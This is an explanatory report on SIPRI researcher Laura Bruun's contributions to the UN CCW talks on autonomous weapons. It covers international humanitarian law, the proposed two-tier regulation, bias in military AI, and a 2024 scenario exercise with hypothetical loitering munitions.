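# Laura Bruun's contribution to the UN talks on autonomous weapons

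## What are the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and what does Laura Bruun do there?

Laura Bruun is a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and disarmament. Since 2021 she has provided research to the governments that meet in Geneva to discuss whether autonomous weapons need new international rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, and first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. Bruun takes part as an outside expert who belongs to no delegation and has no vote.

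### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun (2024) describes an invented example, the Alpha-100. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Soldiers launch it over a zone of 20 square kilometres. For up to two hours, its software compares sensor data with a stored profile of an enemy tank. When the two match, it attacks without needing human confirmation.

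By default, such a weapon needs no human input to pick a target and attack it, though a person may still watch the weapon and be able to override it. The surroundings partly trigger the attack, so people make part of the decision to use force much earlier than with an ordinary weapon. Bruun points out that those who launch it will not necessarily know exactly what it will strike, or where and when, and most of the legal argument in Geneva starts from this uncertainty.

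The UN talks use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Bruun leaves out "lethal" because it describes the effect of using a weapon, while the talks are largely about how the weapon works, and because these systems can injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. Most states would drop the word too. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them, because they worried that a looser definition might include guided missiles. Bruun and her colleagues think these disputes are about more than wording, because states have an interest in which of their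 weapons a future agreement would not restrict.

### The treaty and its expert group

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The main treaty contains general provisions, and five protocols deal with particular weapons: those that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. States have proposed a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, as one possible outcome of the talks. The treaty has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. Some other weapons treaties lack those powers. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing given in New York in May 2025, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks from 2024, stressed that the major military powers are all parties to the CCW.

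CCW parties act by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want. According to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* (2024), a small number of states that keep, develop or use weapons others regard as inhumane have repeatedly vetoed or stalled stronger rules. In den Bosch defends the slow pace because he would rather take extra time over an agreement that everyone joins than settle for a quick one with little support among the militarily significant states. The UN General Assembly in New York, which has also discussed autonomous weapons, can decide without consensus, and some states like it for that reason.

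The subject reached the CCW in 2013. That year Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that without early action the matter would be "taken out of human hands". Brazil and France then suggested a meeting, as Bruun's colleagues Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac recount in SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and each produced a report for the treaty's parties. At the end of 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) to agree on recommendations. The group first met in November 2017. It is open to every party, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend.

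In 2019 the group adopted 11 general guiding principles, among them that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States adopted the principles without choosing between a treaty, a political declaration and a clarification of existing law. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group could not agree on conclusions or recommendations in 2021, and its 2022 report was brief. It made more progress in 2023, when, according to SIPRI's *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space* (2024), its session produced language that could form the basis of a two-tier regulation.

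In November 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, for 2024 to 2026. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, and the wording leaves the choice open, so states that want a treaty and states that oppose one could work on the same draft. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a campaigner's article in Ethik und Militär, called the mandate "weak and without ambition" for much the same reason. The group had to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, and the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. In 2024 and 2025 it met for ten days a year, in two sessions, to discuss a draft called the "rolling text", which in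 den Bosch revised during the talks.

### Three rules of war and two tiers

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. States in the talks accept that it applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what it requires of the people who design and use them. Three IHL rules come up constantly.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military targets. Lawful targets include enemy combatants, members of organised armed groups, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are protected. An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature, but a pick-up truck becomes a target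 only through its use, so it can stop being one within an hour.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must not proceed if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. There is no formula for comparing two such different things, so a commander has to weigh them using the information available.

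Precautions in attack are the practical duties that go with the other two rules. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. Those in charge must call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the civilian harm looks excessive.

Suppose a commander launches the Alpha-100 over a zone that contains tanks and no civilians. Ninety minutes later, a family's car breaks down beside one of the tanks, or the tank's crew climb out to surrender. A pilot overhead might notice and turn away, but the munition relies only on its tank profile. Whether the attack was lawful then depends heavily on what the commander could have foreseen at launch and whether anyone could still have stopped the weapon.

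A growing number of states would deal with such cases through a two-tiered approach. One tier prohibits some types and uses of autonomous weapons, and the other places limits and requirements on all the rest. States had not settled where the line between the tiers should run when Bruun collected these four proposals in 2024:

| What tier 1 would contain | What tier 2 would contain |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions and limits | Positive requirements, meaning things users must do |
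| Limits and requirements on development | Limits and requirements on use |
| Prohibitions | Limits and requirements |
| A prohibition of "fully" autonomous weapons | Limits and requirements on "partially" autonomous weapons |

The choice affects where a given rule goes. If tier 1 holds both prohibitions and limits, for example, a two-hour cap on a loitering munition's flight time goes there with the outright bans, and tier 2 contains only duties such as training operators. If the tiers follow the stages of the weapon's life, a cap built into the design belongs in tier 1, and a commander's decision to allow only two hours belongs in tier 2. A split between "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons would depend mostly on the definition of "fully", and negotiators have struggled for a decade to define the weapon at all.

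Bruun adopts the version of the two-tier approach in which tier 1 prohibits weapons and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and tier 2 sets limits and requirements for the development and use of every other autonomous weapon. She presents this as a way to organise the discussion and does not argue that states must ultimately adopt it. A state can also support two tiers without committing to a treaty. Blanchard and Goussac note in their SIPRI report that the structure suits both a document that restates existing law and one that creates new rules.

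### What Bruun does

Before working on weapons law, Bruun took a first degree in Arabic and Middle Eastern studies in Copenhagen and a master's in international security and law at the University of Southern Denmark, and worked on human rights while living in Egypt and Jordan. According to SIPRI's *Laura Bruun*, she then joined Airwars, a London organisation, where she assessed reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq. She was a research assistant at SIPRI in 2021 and later a researcher. By 2026 she was a senior researcher in its Governance of AI Programme, according to *Laura Bruun*, a contributor page from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also takes part in the talks.

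Researchers at the Geneva talks cannot join or block a consensus, but they can give delegations material for their arguments. The 2024–2026 mandate expressly called for legal, military and technological expertise. In den Bosch, the chair, has called the role of observers, including academics, crucial. His remark is partly a judgement and partly a courtesy to the people in the room, and it does not show that any particular study changed a state's position.

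Bruun's first contribution came in June 2021 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Goussac and Bruun, 2021), which mapped the limits that the law already sets on these weapons. Its stated aim was to help governments form and express their own views. SIPRI presented the report to expert-group delegates at an online briefing on 29 June, five weeks before their August session. The Swiss disarmament ambassador opened the briefing, and Bruun and SIPRI's Sibylle Bauer moderated the discussion. In November Bruun discussed the human role in the use of force in an article on the ICRC's law blog (ICRC, 2021).

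Bruun co-wrote two more reports on the law. With Marta Bo and Vincent Boulanin, she wrote *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which SIPRI published in October 2022 and which asks who answers for breaches of the law. In March 2023 Bruun, Bo and Goussac published a study of what the law permits, prohibits and requires.

Bruun then changed her method. On 22 and 23 January 2024, SIPRI brought government advisers, military lawyers and other experts to Stockholm to examine hypothetical weapons, including the Alpha-100. Bruun's report on the exercise came out in August, and the expert group met at the end of that month. On 28 August, she spoke at a lunchtime event on bias in military AI, held alongside the meeting and hosted by seven governments and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (*What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence*,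 UNIDIR, 2024).

Bias became her main subject at the next session. On 5 March 2025 she led a panel in Geneva with speakers from the ICRC and the governments of Pakistan, Panama and the United Kingdom. SIPRI (2025) counted more than 70 participants from governments and civil society. At the session of 1–5 September, she, Blanchard and Goussac monitored the debate, held bilateral meetings with states and presented recent findings, including a comparison of autonomous weapons with AI systems that advise people on targeting. SIPRI does not record which delegations they met or what resulted from the meetings. In October she took the bias findings to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, at an event that SIPRI organised with Germany.

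Bruun does only part of SIPRI's work at the talks. Boulanin and Goussac presented the institute's report on buying military AI at a side event on 3 March 2026, and SIPRI's account of the event does not mention Bruun. Boulanin also wrote the yearbook's accounts of the talks in the 2023 and 2024 editions. The 2023 account was a section of *Conventional arms control and regulation of new weapon technologies*, a chapter by Davis, Maletta and colleagues. Bruun co-wrote the next two accounts. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, covered the 2024 talks, and the 2026 chapter, written with Jules Palayer and Boulanin, covered the 2025 talks. Bruun thus writes about talks to which she also contributes. When the 2026 chapter reports growing support for two tiers, it cites her own 2024 study alongside the expert group's 2023 report.

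Governments with a stake in the talks paid for some of this research. The Swedish, Dutch and Swiss foreign ministries funded the scenario exercise and the 2024 report, and the German Federal Foreign Office funded the project on bias. The Netherlands supplied the expert group's chair, and Switzerland was one of four states that assisted him. In September 2025, Sweden, Switzerland and Germany were among 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text. Most of the funders wanted the talks to move on to negotiations, but the funding does not show that they shaped Bruun's conclusions, for which she takes sole responsibility in the 2024 report.

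## What does Bruun say existing law and earlier treaties offer?

The disagreement over what IHL requires of people who use autonomous weapons raises practical questions, such as how much a commander must know before launching a weapon like the Alpha-100 and whether anyone must watch it afterwards. States may need only to restate existing law if it already settles such questions, but otherwise they may need new rules. From the legal studies she wrote between 2021 and 2023, most of them with colleagues, Bruun concluded that the law limits these weapons but leaves much of the human role undefined.

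### Limits that already exist

In the June 2021 report that Bruun co-wrote, Boulanin and colleagues listed four grounds on which any weapon, autonomous or not, is unlawful wherever it is used. A treaty may already ban it, as with poison or blinding lasers. It may cause unnecessary suffering. It may be indiscriminate by nature, because users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects. Or it may be likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Each use of a weapon that avoids all four is still subject to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

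The authors derived three conditions for lawful use from these rules. Users must be able to foresee reliably what the weapon will do. They must be able to control its operation so that its effects stay within the law. And investigators must be able to trace what happened back to the people responsible. A weapon that keeps learning after launch might fail the first condition, and so might a well-tested one if a commander sends it somewhere too changeable to predict. No treaty lists these conditions. The authors infer them from what the existing rules presuppose, and they qualify this reading with "arguably".

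Boulanin and colleagues found that states and experts hold two broad views on how much IHL requires people to do themselves. One is that the law is about effects, so armed forces may combine people and machines however they like as long as the results are lawful. The other is that the law also requires people to make certain judgements. When assessing proportionality, for example, someone who takes the first view might accept that programmers could turn "excessive" civilian harm into a set of indicators, and that nobody would need to supervise the software if it proved accurate enough in the circumstances. On the second view, "excessive" is a value judgement that people will always have to make, however good the software becomes. Both camps agree that users must foresee whether an attack could have unlawful effects.

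They also disagree about ethics. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, argues that the principle of humanity requires compassion, which machines lack. It relies on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people in cases no treaty covers under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause creates binding law or only offers moral guidance. Russia, by contrast, has told the expert group that autonomous weapons make accidental attacks on civilians less likely because they remove errors caused by an operator's mental state or moral attitudes.

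The 2021 report mapped these positions without choosing between them. *Autonomous weapon systems*, which Bruun (2021) wrote alone that November, went somewhat further. She argued that IHL is clear about which effects are unlawful but less clear about how people may produce lawful ones, and that states should therefore clarify who must do what, when and where. They might ask, for example, how far ahead a commander can weigh proportionality when the surroundings keep changing, and who else has to take part. She suggested working through scenarios and varying such factors, which SIPRI did just over two years later.

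### What the law permits and prohibits

Before that, SIPRI put the legal questions to 27 experts from states, international organisations and universities, who met in Stockholm in November 2022. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) combines the participants' views with states' submissions to the expert group. The British foreign ministry funded the project. Bruun and her co-authors acknowledge that space was limited, that some smaller governments could not spare a legal adviser and that everyone had to work in English. Agreement among the participants is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the CCW's 128 parties would be.

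The participants saw nothing in IHL that stops people from relying on autonomous functions for part of a targeting decision, but they agreed that this reliance has limits. They reasoned that some duties fall expressly on people, such as those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, that nobody can hold a machine to account, and that some judgements depend too heavily on context. Some participants also cited the Martens Clause. The participants paid particular attention to the rule that an attacker must presume a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Engineers might be able to program a form of doubt into a weapon, and most participants would welcome that as an extra safeguard, but not as a replacement for a person's judgement.

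The United States and the United Kingdom accept more reliance on autonomous weapons than many other states do. They argue that the law does not prevent a high degree of reliance, as long as decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. In their view, people can exercise their judgement well before the weapon strikes if the technology and circumstances allow.

The experts had more trouble with the word "specific". Attackers must direct an attack at "a specific military objective", which lawyers have traditionally read as one person or object. The Alpha-100 has no such target when it takes off, since any tank in the zone might match its profile. Some participants thought a whole class of targets could count as specific, which would allow such a weapon. Others pointed to a rule against treating separate targets in a populated area as one. On their reading, the law might forbid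 programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets on one mission. The standard commentaries on the treaty do not explain what "specific" means here.

Participants agreed more easily about extreme cases. They considered a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves, unlawful. But they split over weapons that keep learning during use. A handful considered these indiscriminate however they were used, while a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if its makers tested that ability first. The United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where a weapon will strike, provided the weapon stays within its programmed target profile and a set area. IHL sets no maximum error rate that could settle the matter.

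As for what users must know, the participants named six things:

- which kinds of people or objects the weapon could attack;
- what will influence whether and when it attacks;
- how the surroundings could affect it;
- how and when the user can intervene;
- what bears on the lawfulness of the attack;
- how it might malfunction or mistake its target.

Several thought it unrealistic to demand deep knowledge of the programming as well. The list is useful because an army could base training on it, though it leaves open how certain a user must be about any of the six.

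### The case of "feasible precautions"

IHL does not specify exactly which precautions are feasible. States agree that this depends on the circumstances, including the military advantage at stake, the danger to the attacker's own forces, the nature of the target and the other weapons available. They disagree about whether a person has to stay involved after launch.

Bruun and colleagues report that a number of states infer from the duty to call off an unlawful attack that someone must be in a position to notice a problem. The ICRC, among others, would require specific precautions for every use, including limits on the types of target, duration, area and scale, and a design that lets people intervene and switch the weapon off. Germany reads the same rule differently. It has argued that precautions do not necessarily require human intervention if users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon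 will behave foreseeably and lawfully, and that the weapon can lawfully deactivate itself if necessary.

The two readings could lead to different verdicts on the commander whose Alpha-100 is circling when a tank crew climbs out to surrender. Under the stricter reading, it would be hard to justify launching the munition with no means of calling it back. Under Germany's reading, the commander might have done enough if they had good reason to expect the weapon to act lawfully for the full two hours.

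States also disagree about when an attack begins. This matters because each new attack needs its own legal assessment and precautions. The United States thinks activating a weapon might not be an attack, and a single firing might be only part of one. Some workshop participants disagreed, saying that "every shot is an attack". If a commander releases ten munitions over the same zone, the American approach might allow one assessment for the whole operation, while the other would require ten.

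Participants also disagreed about whether the duty to take precautions must influence a weapon's design. Some argued that it must, because users can only cancel an attack if developers have given them the means. Others regarded a fail-safe as just one feature for the commander to consider when choosing a weapon. On that view, a weapon that nobody can recall could still be lawful in limited circumstances.

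Bruun and her co-authors do not say which reading is legally correct. They think the answers depend so much on context that states should compare their readings against concrete scenarios, which was their main recommendation. Some states and experts value the law's vagueness because it gives commanders flexibility, while others see a gap that new rules should fill.

### Who answers for a violation

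Such vagueness also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) observed that the expert group had mostly discussed what people should do in future and paid less attention to how to establish responsibility after something went wrong. They examined state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. A state is responsible for any breach of IHL by its agents, but an individual can be prosecuted only for certain serious violations, and a court must also establish the person's state of mind, such as an intention to attack civilians or knowledge that the civilian harm would be excessive.

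If the Alpha-100 kills the family whose car has broken down beside a tank, and the commander never checked whether civilians used the road, the state may have breached its duty to take precautions. The case for prosecuting the commander would be much less certain, because lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. The commander might also blame the software. According to Bruun and her colleagues' 2023 report, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended incident is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction and the armed forces had taken enough care. But states refer to "accidents", "malfunctions" and "technical errors", and it is unclear whether these terms mean the same thing.

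Bo and colleagues also note that developers, buyers, planners and commanders may all influence one strike, so investigators may struggle to find who made the decisive mistake, and that AI can be opaque even to experts. But an autonomous weapon can keep digital logs, which might help investigators connect an outcome to particular decisions. Bo and colleagues avoid predicting which effect will be stronger. They recommend that states identify technical features that make responsibility hard to trace, partly because this could help states decide which weapons to prohibit.

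### How bias engages the law

Bruun also applies these duties to bias, a particular kind of error. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) suggests using "bias" to mean a systematic skew in a system's performance that makes it behave differently without justification. *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, post of 28 August 2025) describes two ways such a skew can harm civilians.

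The system may mistake civilians for enemies. For example, developers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status without realising that migrant workers use them heavily, or train a system to classify groups of armed men as targets when local men carry rifles for hunting or at festivals. The danger is greatest with fighters who wear no uniform, because developers must then base the target profile on assumptions about behaviour. A system may also mistake a peaceful gathering for a temporary command centre if its training data do not reflect local religious practice.

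The system may also fail to detect civilians at all. If few people in wheelchairs appear in the training data, software that estimates how many civilians are near a target may not count them. A commander would then judge proportionality using a figure that is too low. When AI is used only for advice, its mistakes cause harm if people act on them, but an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target attacks it directly.

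Misidentification can breach the rule of distinction and the duty to verify targets, and a failure to detect civilians can undermine proportionality. Bruun and Bo put most weight on precautions, especially the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. They write that this duty arguably covers the whole civilian population, including people of different ages, genders, ethnicities and disabilities. If so, reducing bias may be a legal obligation, not just good practice. They also raise the ban on "adverse distinction", which forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and sex. That ban clearly protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to targeting. The constant-care argument is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on this dispute.

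Bruun and Bo's examples are hypothetical, and their research drew on interviews and a workshop. They can explain how bias could cause harm, but not how often it does. They consider bias nearly impossible to eliminate, so they look for ways to reduce the risk. More representative data would help, but armed forces would have to collect more information about local people, which could mean more surveillance. When AI gives advice, people can catch some of its errors. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no chance to check after launch, so users have to exercise control beforehand by keeping it out of situations where it would have to assess people's behaviour or characteristics. Their example of a low-risk use is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians.

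States had heard much of this argument at the panel Bruun led in Geneva in March 2025. According to SIPRI, the speakers warned that overlooking bias about gender, ability and culture could lead autonomous weapons to misidentify targets and cause disproportionate harm. They also identified steps states could take. The United Kingdom, which reads IHL as allowing extensive reliance on autonomous functions, sent a speaker. Its participation suggests that states can discuss bias without first resolving the larger dispute over how much reliance IHL allows.

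### Prohibiting without a defined class of weapon

Earlier weapons treaties may show how to answer questions that existing law leaves open. Bruun drew three lessons from them in an article published on the ICRC's blog on 13 June 2024. Two are about drafting, and the third is about ethics and national interests. The first is that a prohibition does not have to be based on a clearly defined class of weapon.

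Bruun finds that states have defined prohibitions in four ways. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons describe the weapon physically. The rules on mines refer to a function, covering devices that explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers refers to an effect, permanent blindness. Its protocol on incendiary weapons prohibits a use, dropping them from the air on targets within a concentration of civilians. The categories overlap, and Bruun also lists blinding lasers under physical description.

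India holds that states must define autonomous weapons first, because otherwise they cannot know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine reply that the technology is still developing, and that autonomy is a capability armed forces can add to existing weapons rather than a separate type of weapon. A software update might turn a drone that waits for a soldier's approval into one that does not, and a definition based on hardware would not reflect the change.

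Bruun's history partly supports Pakistan and Palestine, because it shows that states can base a prohibition on what a weapon does or how people use it. But the incendiary weapons protocol still has to define incendiary weapons before it can restrict where anyone drops them. India could fairly answer that a ban on certain functions must define those functions just as exactly, and negotiators have already argued over whether "identify" should be listed with "select" and "engage".

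Bruun considers function the most relevant of the four bases to explore for autonomous weapons. She describes states as concerned that some autonomous functions may prevent people from meeting their obligations under IHL, or prevent investigators from attributing responsibility for an unlawful act. States could therefore explore a ban on functions that deny users the necessary control over targeting decisions. The debate would then shift from how to define the weapon to what "necessary control" means. Germany and the ICRC, for instance, differ on that, but the debate would at least address states' concerns.

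### Using restrictions to spell out the law

Bruun's second lesson is that restrictions can clarify what IHL requires for a particular weapon. The CCW's amended protocol on mines turns a general duty to protect civilians into instructions about marking, fencing and clearing mined areas, which soldiers can follow without first working out what "feasible" means. The incendiary weapons protocol has specific rules for air-delivered weapons, and the protocol on blinding lasers specifies training for armed forces as a precaution.

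The second tier of an agreement on autonomous weapons could work in the same way. In 2024 Bruun saw signs of agreement that this tier might limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require measures such as training. These are close to the precautions that the ICRC wants in every case. States could apply a time limit on the Alpha-100's flight without settling whether IHL is only about effects or also requires human judgement. But a state that thinks the law already allows longer flights may see the limit as a new obligation, even if others call it a clarification.

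### Regulating how people decide

Bruun does not think the older treaties provide a complete model. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury that the law condemns, and unlike chemical weapons they are not necessarily unlawful as a class. The same warhead can destroy the same tank whether a soldier or a computer selected the target, and the difference lies in how that decision was made. States therefore have to consider, "perhaps for the first time" in arms control, whether to regulate a decision-making process instead of a technology. Such an agreement would set out what people must do to comply with IHL, and the limits on autonomous functions would follow from that.

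She had been moving towards this idea since 2021, when she urged states to consider how the law should address the human role, regardless of the technology used. It would suit AI systems that advise soldiers on targets, which raise similar questions even though a person gives the final order. But it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but to find out whether a commander understood a weapon and could have stopped it, they would need orders, training records and digital logs, most of them held by the state that launched the attack.

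## What did her scenario exercise find about prohibitions and limits?

In earlier research, Bruun repeatedly found that states struggled to name limits on autonomous weapons in the abstract because, they said, the limits depend on context. At the Stockholm exercise in January 2024, government advisers and other experts judged particular weapons and missions. They largely agreed on what users should know and do, but agreed on very few outright prohibitions.

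### How the exercise worked

In her August 2024 report, Bruun thanks 22 experts by name. SIPRI counted 25 military lawyers and government advisers, plus several other experts, so she may not have named everyone. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Bruun therefore doesn't attribute views to any participant or government, and she uses words like "most" and "about half" instead of numbers to describe how many held each view.

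SIPRI's team made up two loitering munitions for the exercise, the Alpha-100 for attacking tanks and the Beta-100 for attacking people. Each had two variations with different software, targets or surroundings. Bruun wanted to explore three questions that states disagree on: which objects and people these weapons must never attack, whether anyone may use them where civilians are present, and how predictable, controllable and traceable they must be.

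The discussion had two phases, matching the two tiers. Participants first reviewed each weapon's design and intended use, much as a government reviews a new weapon, but they could raise ethical and policy objections as well as legal ones. They could judge the weapon permissible, permissible with limits, or off-limits, or they could ask for more information. They then read about a specific mission and listed the controls it would need, such as a shorter flight or a way to deactivate the weapon.

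Fixed cases make it easier to see why people disagree. Two diplomats arguing about "unpredictable" weapons may have different machines in mind. If they still disagree after reading the same specifications, they more likely differ over the law, ethics or how much risk to accept.

### From tanks to pick-up trucks

IHL recognises some objects as targets by nature, like tanks, and others by use, like pick-up trucks. It also recognises targets by location, such as a mountain pass, and by purpose, meaning how the enemy intends to use them. The Alpha-100 cases began with tanks and ended with civilian trucks that soldiers had taken over.

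In the base case, the Alpha-100 applies fixed rules about shape, heat and height to data from infrared cameras and laser sensors. In tests it recognised targets with 85% accuracy on open ground in clear weather, and 65% in cluttered surroundings. It cannot recognise people or identify civilian objects. The mission takes place in an unpopulated combat zone where nobody has seen civilians since the war began. The enemy may jam communications, and nobody could then call the weapon back.

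Most participants tolerated this use. A tank would presumably still be a lawful target two hours later, so users could make the legal judgement well before the strike. Some would have allowed attacks only on large, stationary targets of significant military value. A few objected to attacks on crewed tanks because they thought it dehumanising for an autonomous weapon to harm people, even indirectly.

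Yet many participants considered 85% accuracy too low in any context. Bruun does not reconcile the two results. Participants may have accepted tanks as a type of target but rejected this weapon. The figure is also ambiguous, because the specifications do not separate missed tanks from false alarms. Missing a tank wastes a munition, but mistaking a tractor for a tank could kill a farmer. Some participants would accept the 15% failure rate if a weapon that failed hit the ground without causing excessive harm. They agreed that accuracy of 50% or less would probably make a weapon inherently indiscriminate.

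The first variation, called the Alpha-500, used machine learning software trained on labelled examples, which raised its accuracy to 95% and cut the error rate by two-thirds. It could distinguish a tank from a bus, and it deactivated itself if it detected a civilian object within 20 metres of a target. About half the participants still considered machine learning off-limits in itself, because they thought users could not understand such a system well enough to anticipate and control what it would do. An engineer can read the Alpha-100's rules and work out what might fool it, which is much harder with a trained model. The other half thought strict limits on time and area could compensate.

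The surroundings changed along with the technology, so the exercise did not isolate the effect of machine learning. The Alpha-500's mission took place between two villages, where civilians might be present. Its 95% accuracy applied only to controlled, uncluttered conditions, and participants had no figure for cluttered ground, where the original weapon's accuracy dropped to 65%. The possible presence of civilians may have added to their unease, although the objection Bruun reports was to machine learning itself.

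The second variation could also attack pick-up trucks with mounted turrets, with 88% accuracy on open ground. The mission centred on a highway that civilians normally used, though drones had detected none there since the war began. All participants wanted significantly stricter controls. More than half would rule out autonomous attacks on any object that is not military by nature, because its status could change after launch. Some also doubted that the software could distinguish a turret from a civilian object of similar shape. The others opposed a categorical ban because they thought such an attack could be lawful, and sometimes preferable, depending on the truck's location, its military value and the other weapons available.

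The ICRC takes the stricter view in a position paper it updated in March 2026. It would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature. It warns that a weapon built to strike soldiers' converted utility trucks could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Bruun explains these reactions by distinguishing three sources of unpredictability:

| Case | System | Target | Environment | Response |
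|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Fixed rules | Tanks | No civilians seen | Most tolerated it |
| Alpha-500 | Machine learning | Tanks | Civilians possible | About half rejected machine learning |
| Alpha-500 with added targets | Machine learning | Armed pick-up trucks | Civilians possible | More than half ruled out such targets |

Most participants considered a combination problematic, if not impermissible, once more than one of the three elements was unpredictable. They might accept a less predictable system, for example, if the target was a tank and no civilians were nearby. The cases in the table fit this pattern but cannot show exactly where the threshold lies, because the first has no unpredictable element, unless its 85% accuracy counts as one, and the others have two and three. To test the threshold, SIPRI would have needed a case that changed only one element, such as the Alpha-500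 over the original empty combat zone.

### Attacks on people

The Beta-100 is designed to clear trenches and can search an area of up to 15 square kilometres for 20 minutes, looking for people who are visibly armed and in uniform. Its software uses deep learning, a form of machine learning, and its makers trained it on images of saws, shovels and video cameras so that it would not mistake these objects for weapons. It does not fire if it detects someone raising their arms in surrender. Its accuracy is 85% in good conditions and 65% at night. The mission is in unpopulated mountains, though medical staff or journalists might be there.

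Participants split evenly over whether such a weapon could ever be permissible. Opponents thought the risk to wounded or surrendering soldiers was too high, because software cannot reliably translate the signs of either condition into data. The ICRC's paper contains examples that support this view. States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate, a sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to fire it, and an unconscious soldier cannot make any gesture.

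Supporters replied that the user, not the weapon, decides whether the people in the trench are lawful targets, and does so when activating the weapon. They argued that existing practice allows some delay between that judgement and the strike. This is true of artillery, since a shell cannot be recalled if someone surrenders while it is in flight. But the situation in a trench can change a lot in 20 minutes, and the Beta-100 selects its targets during that time. Supporters accepted that the weapon would need very strict limits on area and duration.

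Several participants saw no strong legal basis for a ban but would still not use the weapon. Some thought reducing a person to data points violated human dignity, and a few worried about proliferation, escalation and malicious users. These objections would remain even if engineers built a weapon that could recognise surrender.

Participants agreed far more about civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers dispute what counts as taking part. Every participant found unacceptable a version of the Beta-100 that inferred an intent to use force from weapons, posture and facial expression. A few might have reconsidered if the weapon responded to actions such as firing a gun, but almost all thought nobody should ever design or use an autonomous weapon to attack these civilians.

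The wider dispute over anti-personnel weapons continued after the exercise. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC called for a treaty that would ban them along with unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again made the case for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

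### Civilians, control and traceability

Participants also disagreed about whether to rule out autonomous weapons wherever civilians are present. Some argued that users could not reliably predict civilian harm where people move around. Others accepted that lawful uses might exist but thought they were too rare to justify the general risk.

Bruun reports that the United States has argued the opposite in Geneva, saying a ban could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". When forces defend a populated area, an accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead might endanger fewer civilians than a conventional one. Some participants likewise preferred tighter limits on time and area to a ban, or would accept more risk if the target was valuable enough. One Beta-100 variation, for example, is a substitute for an airstrike. It uses facial recognition to find senior officers in cities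 and carries at most 1.5 kilograms. The American argument is persuasive if the alternative is a heavier weapon, but much less so if commanders could wait or use a weapon that someone can supervise.

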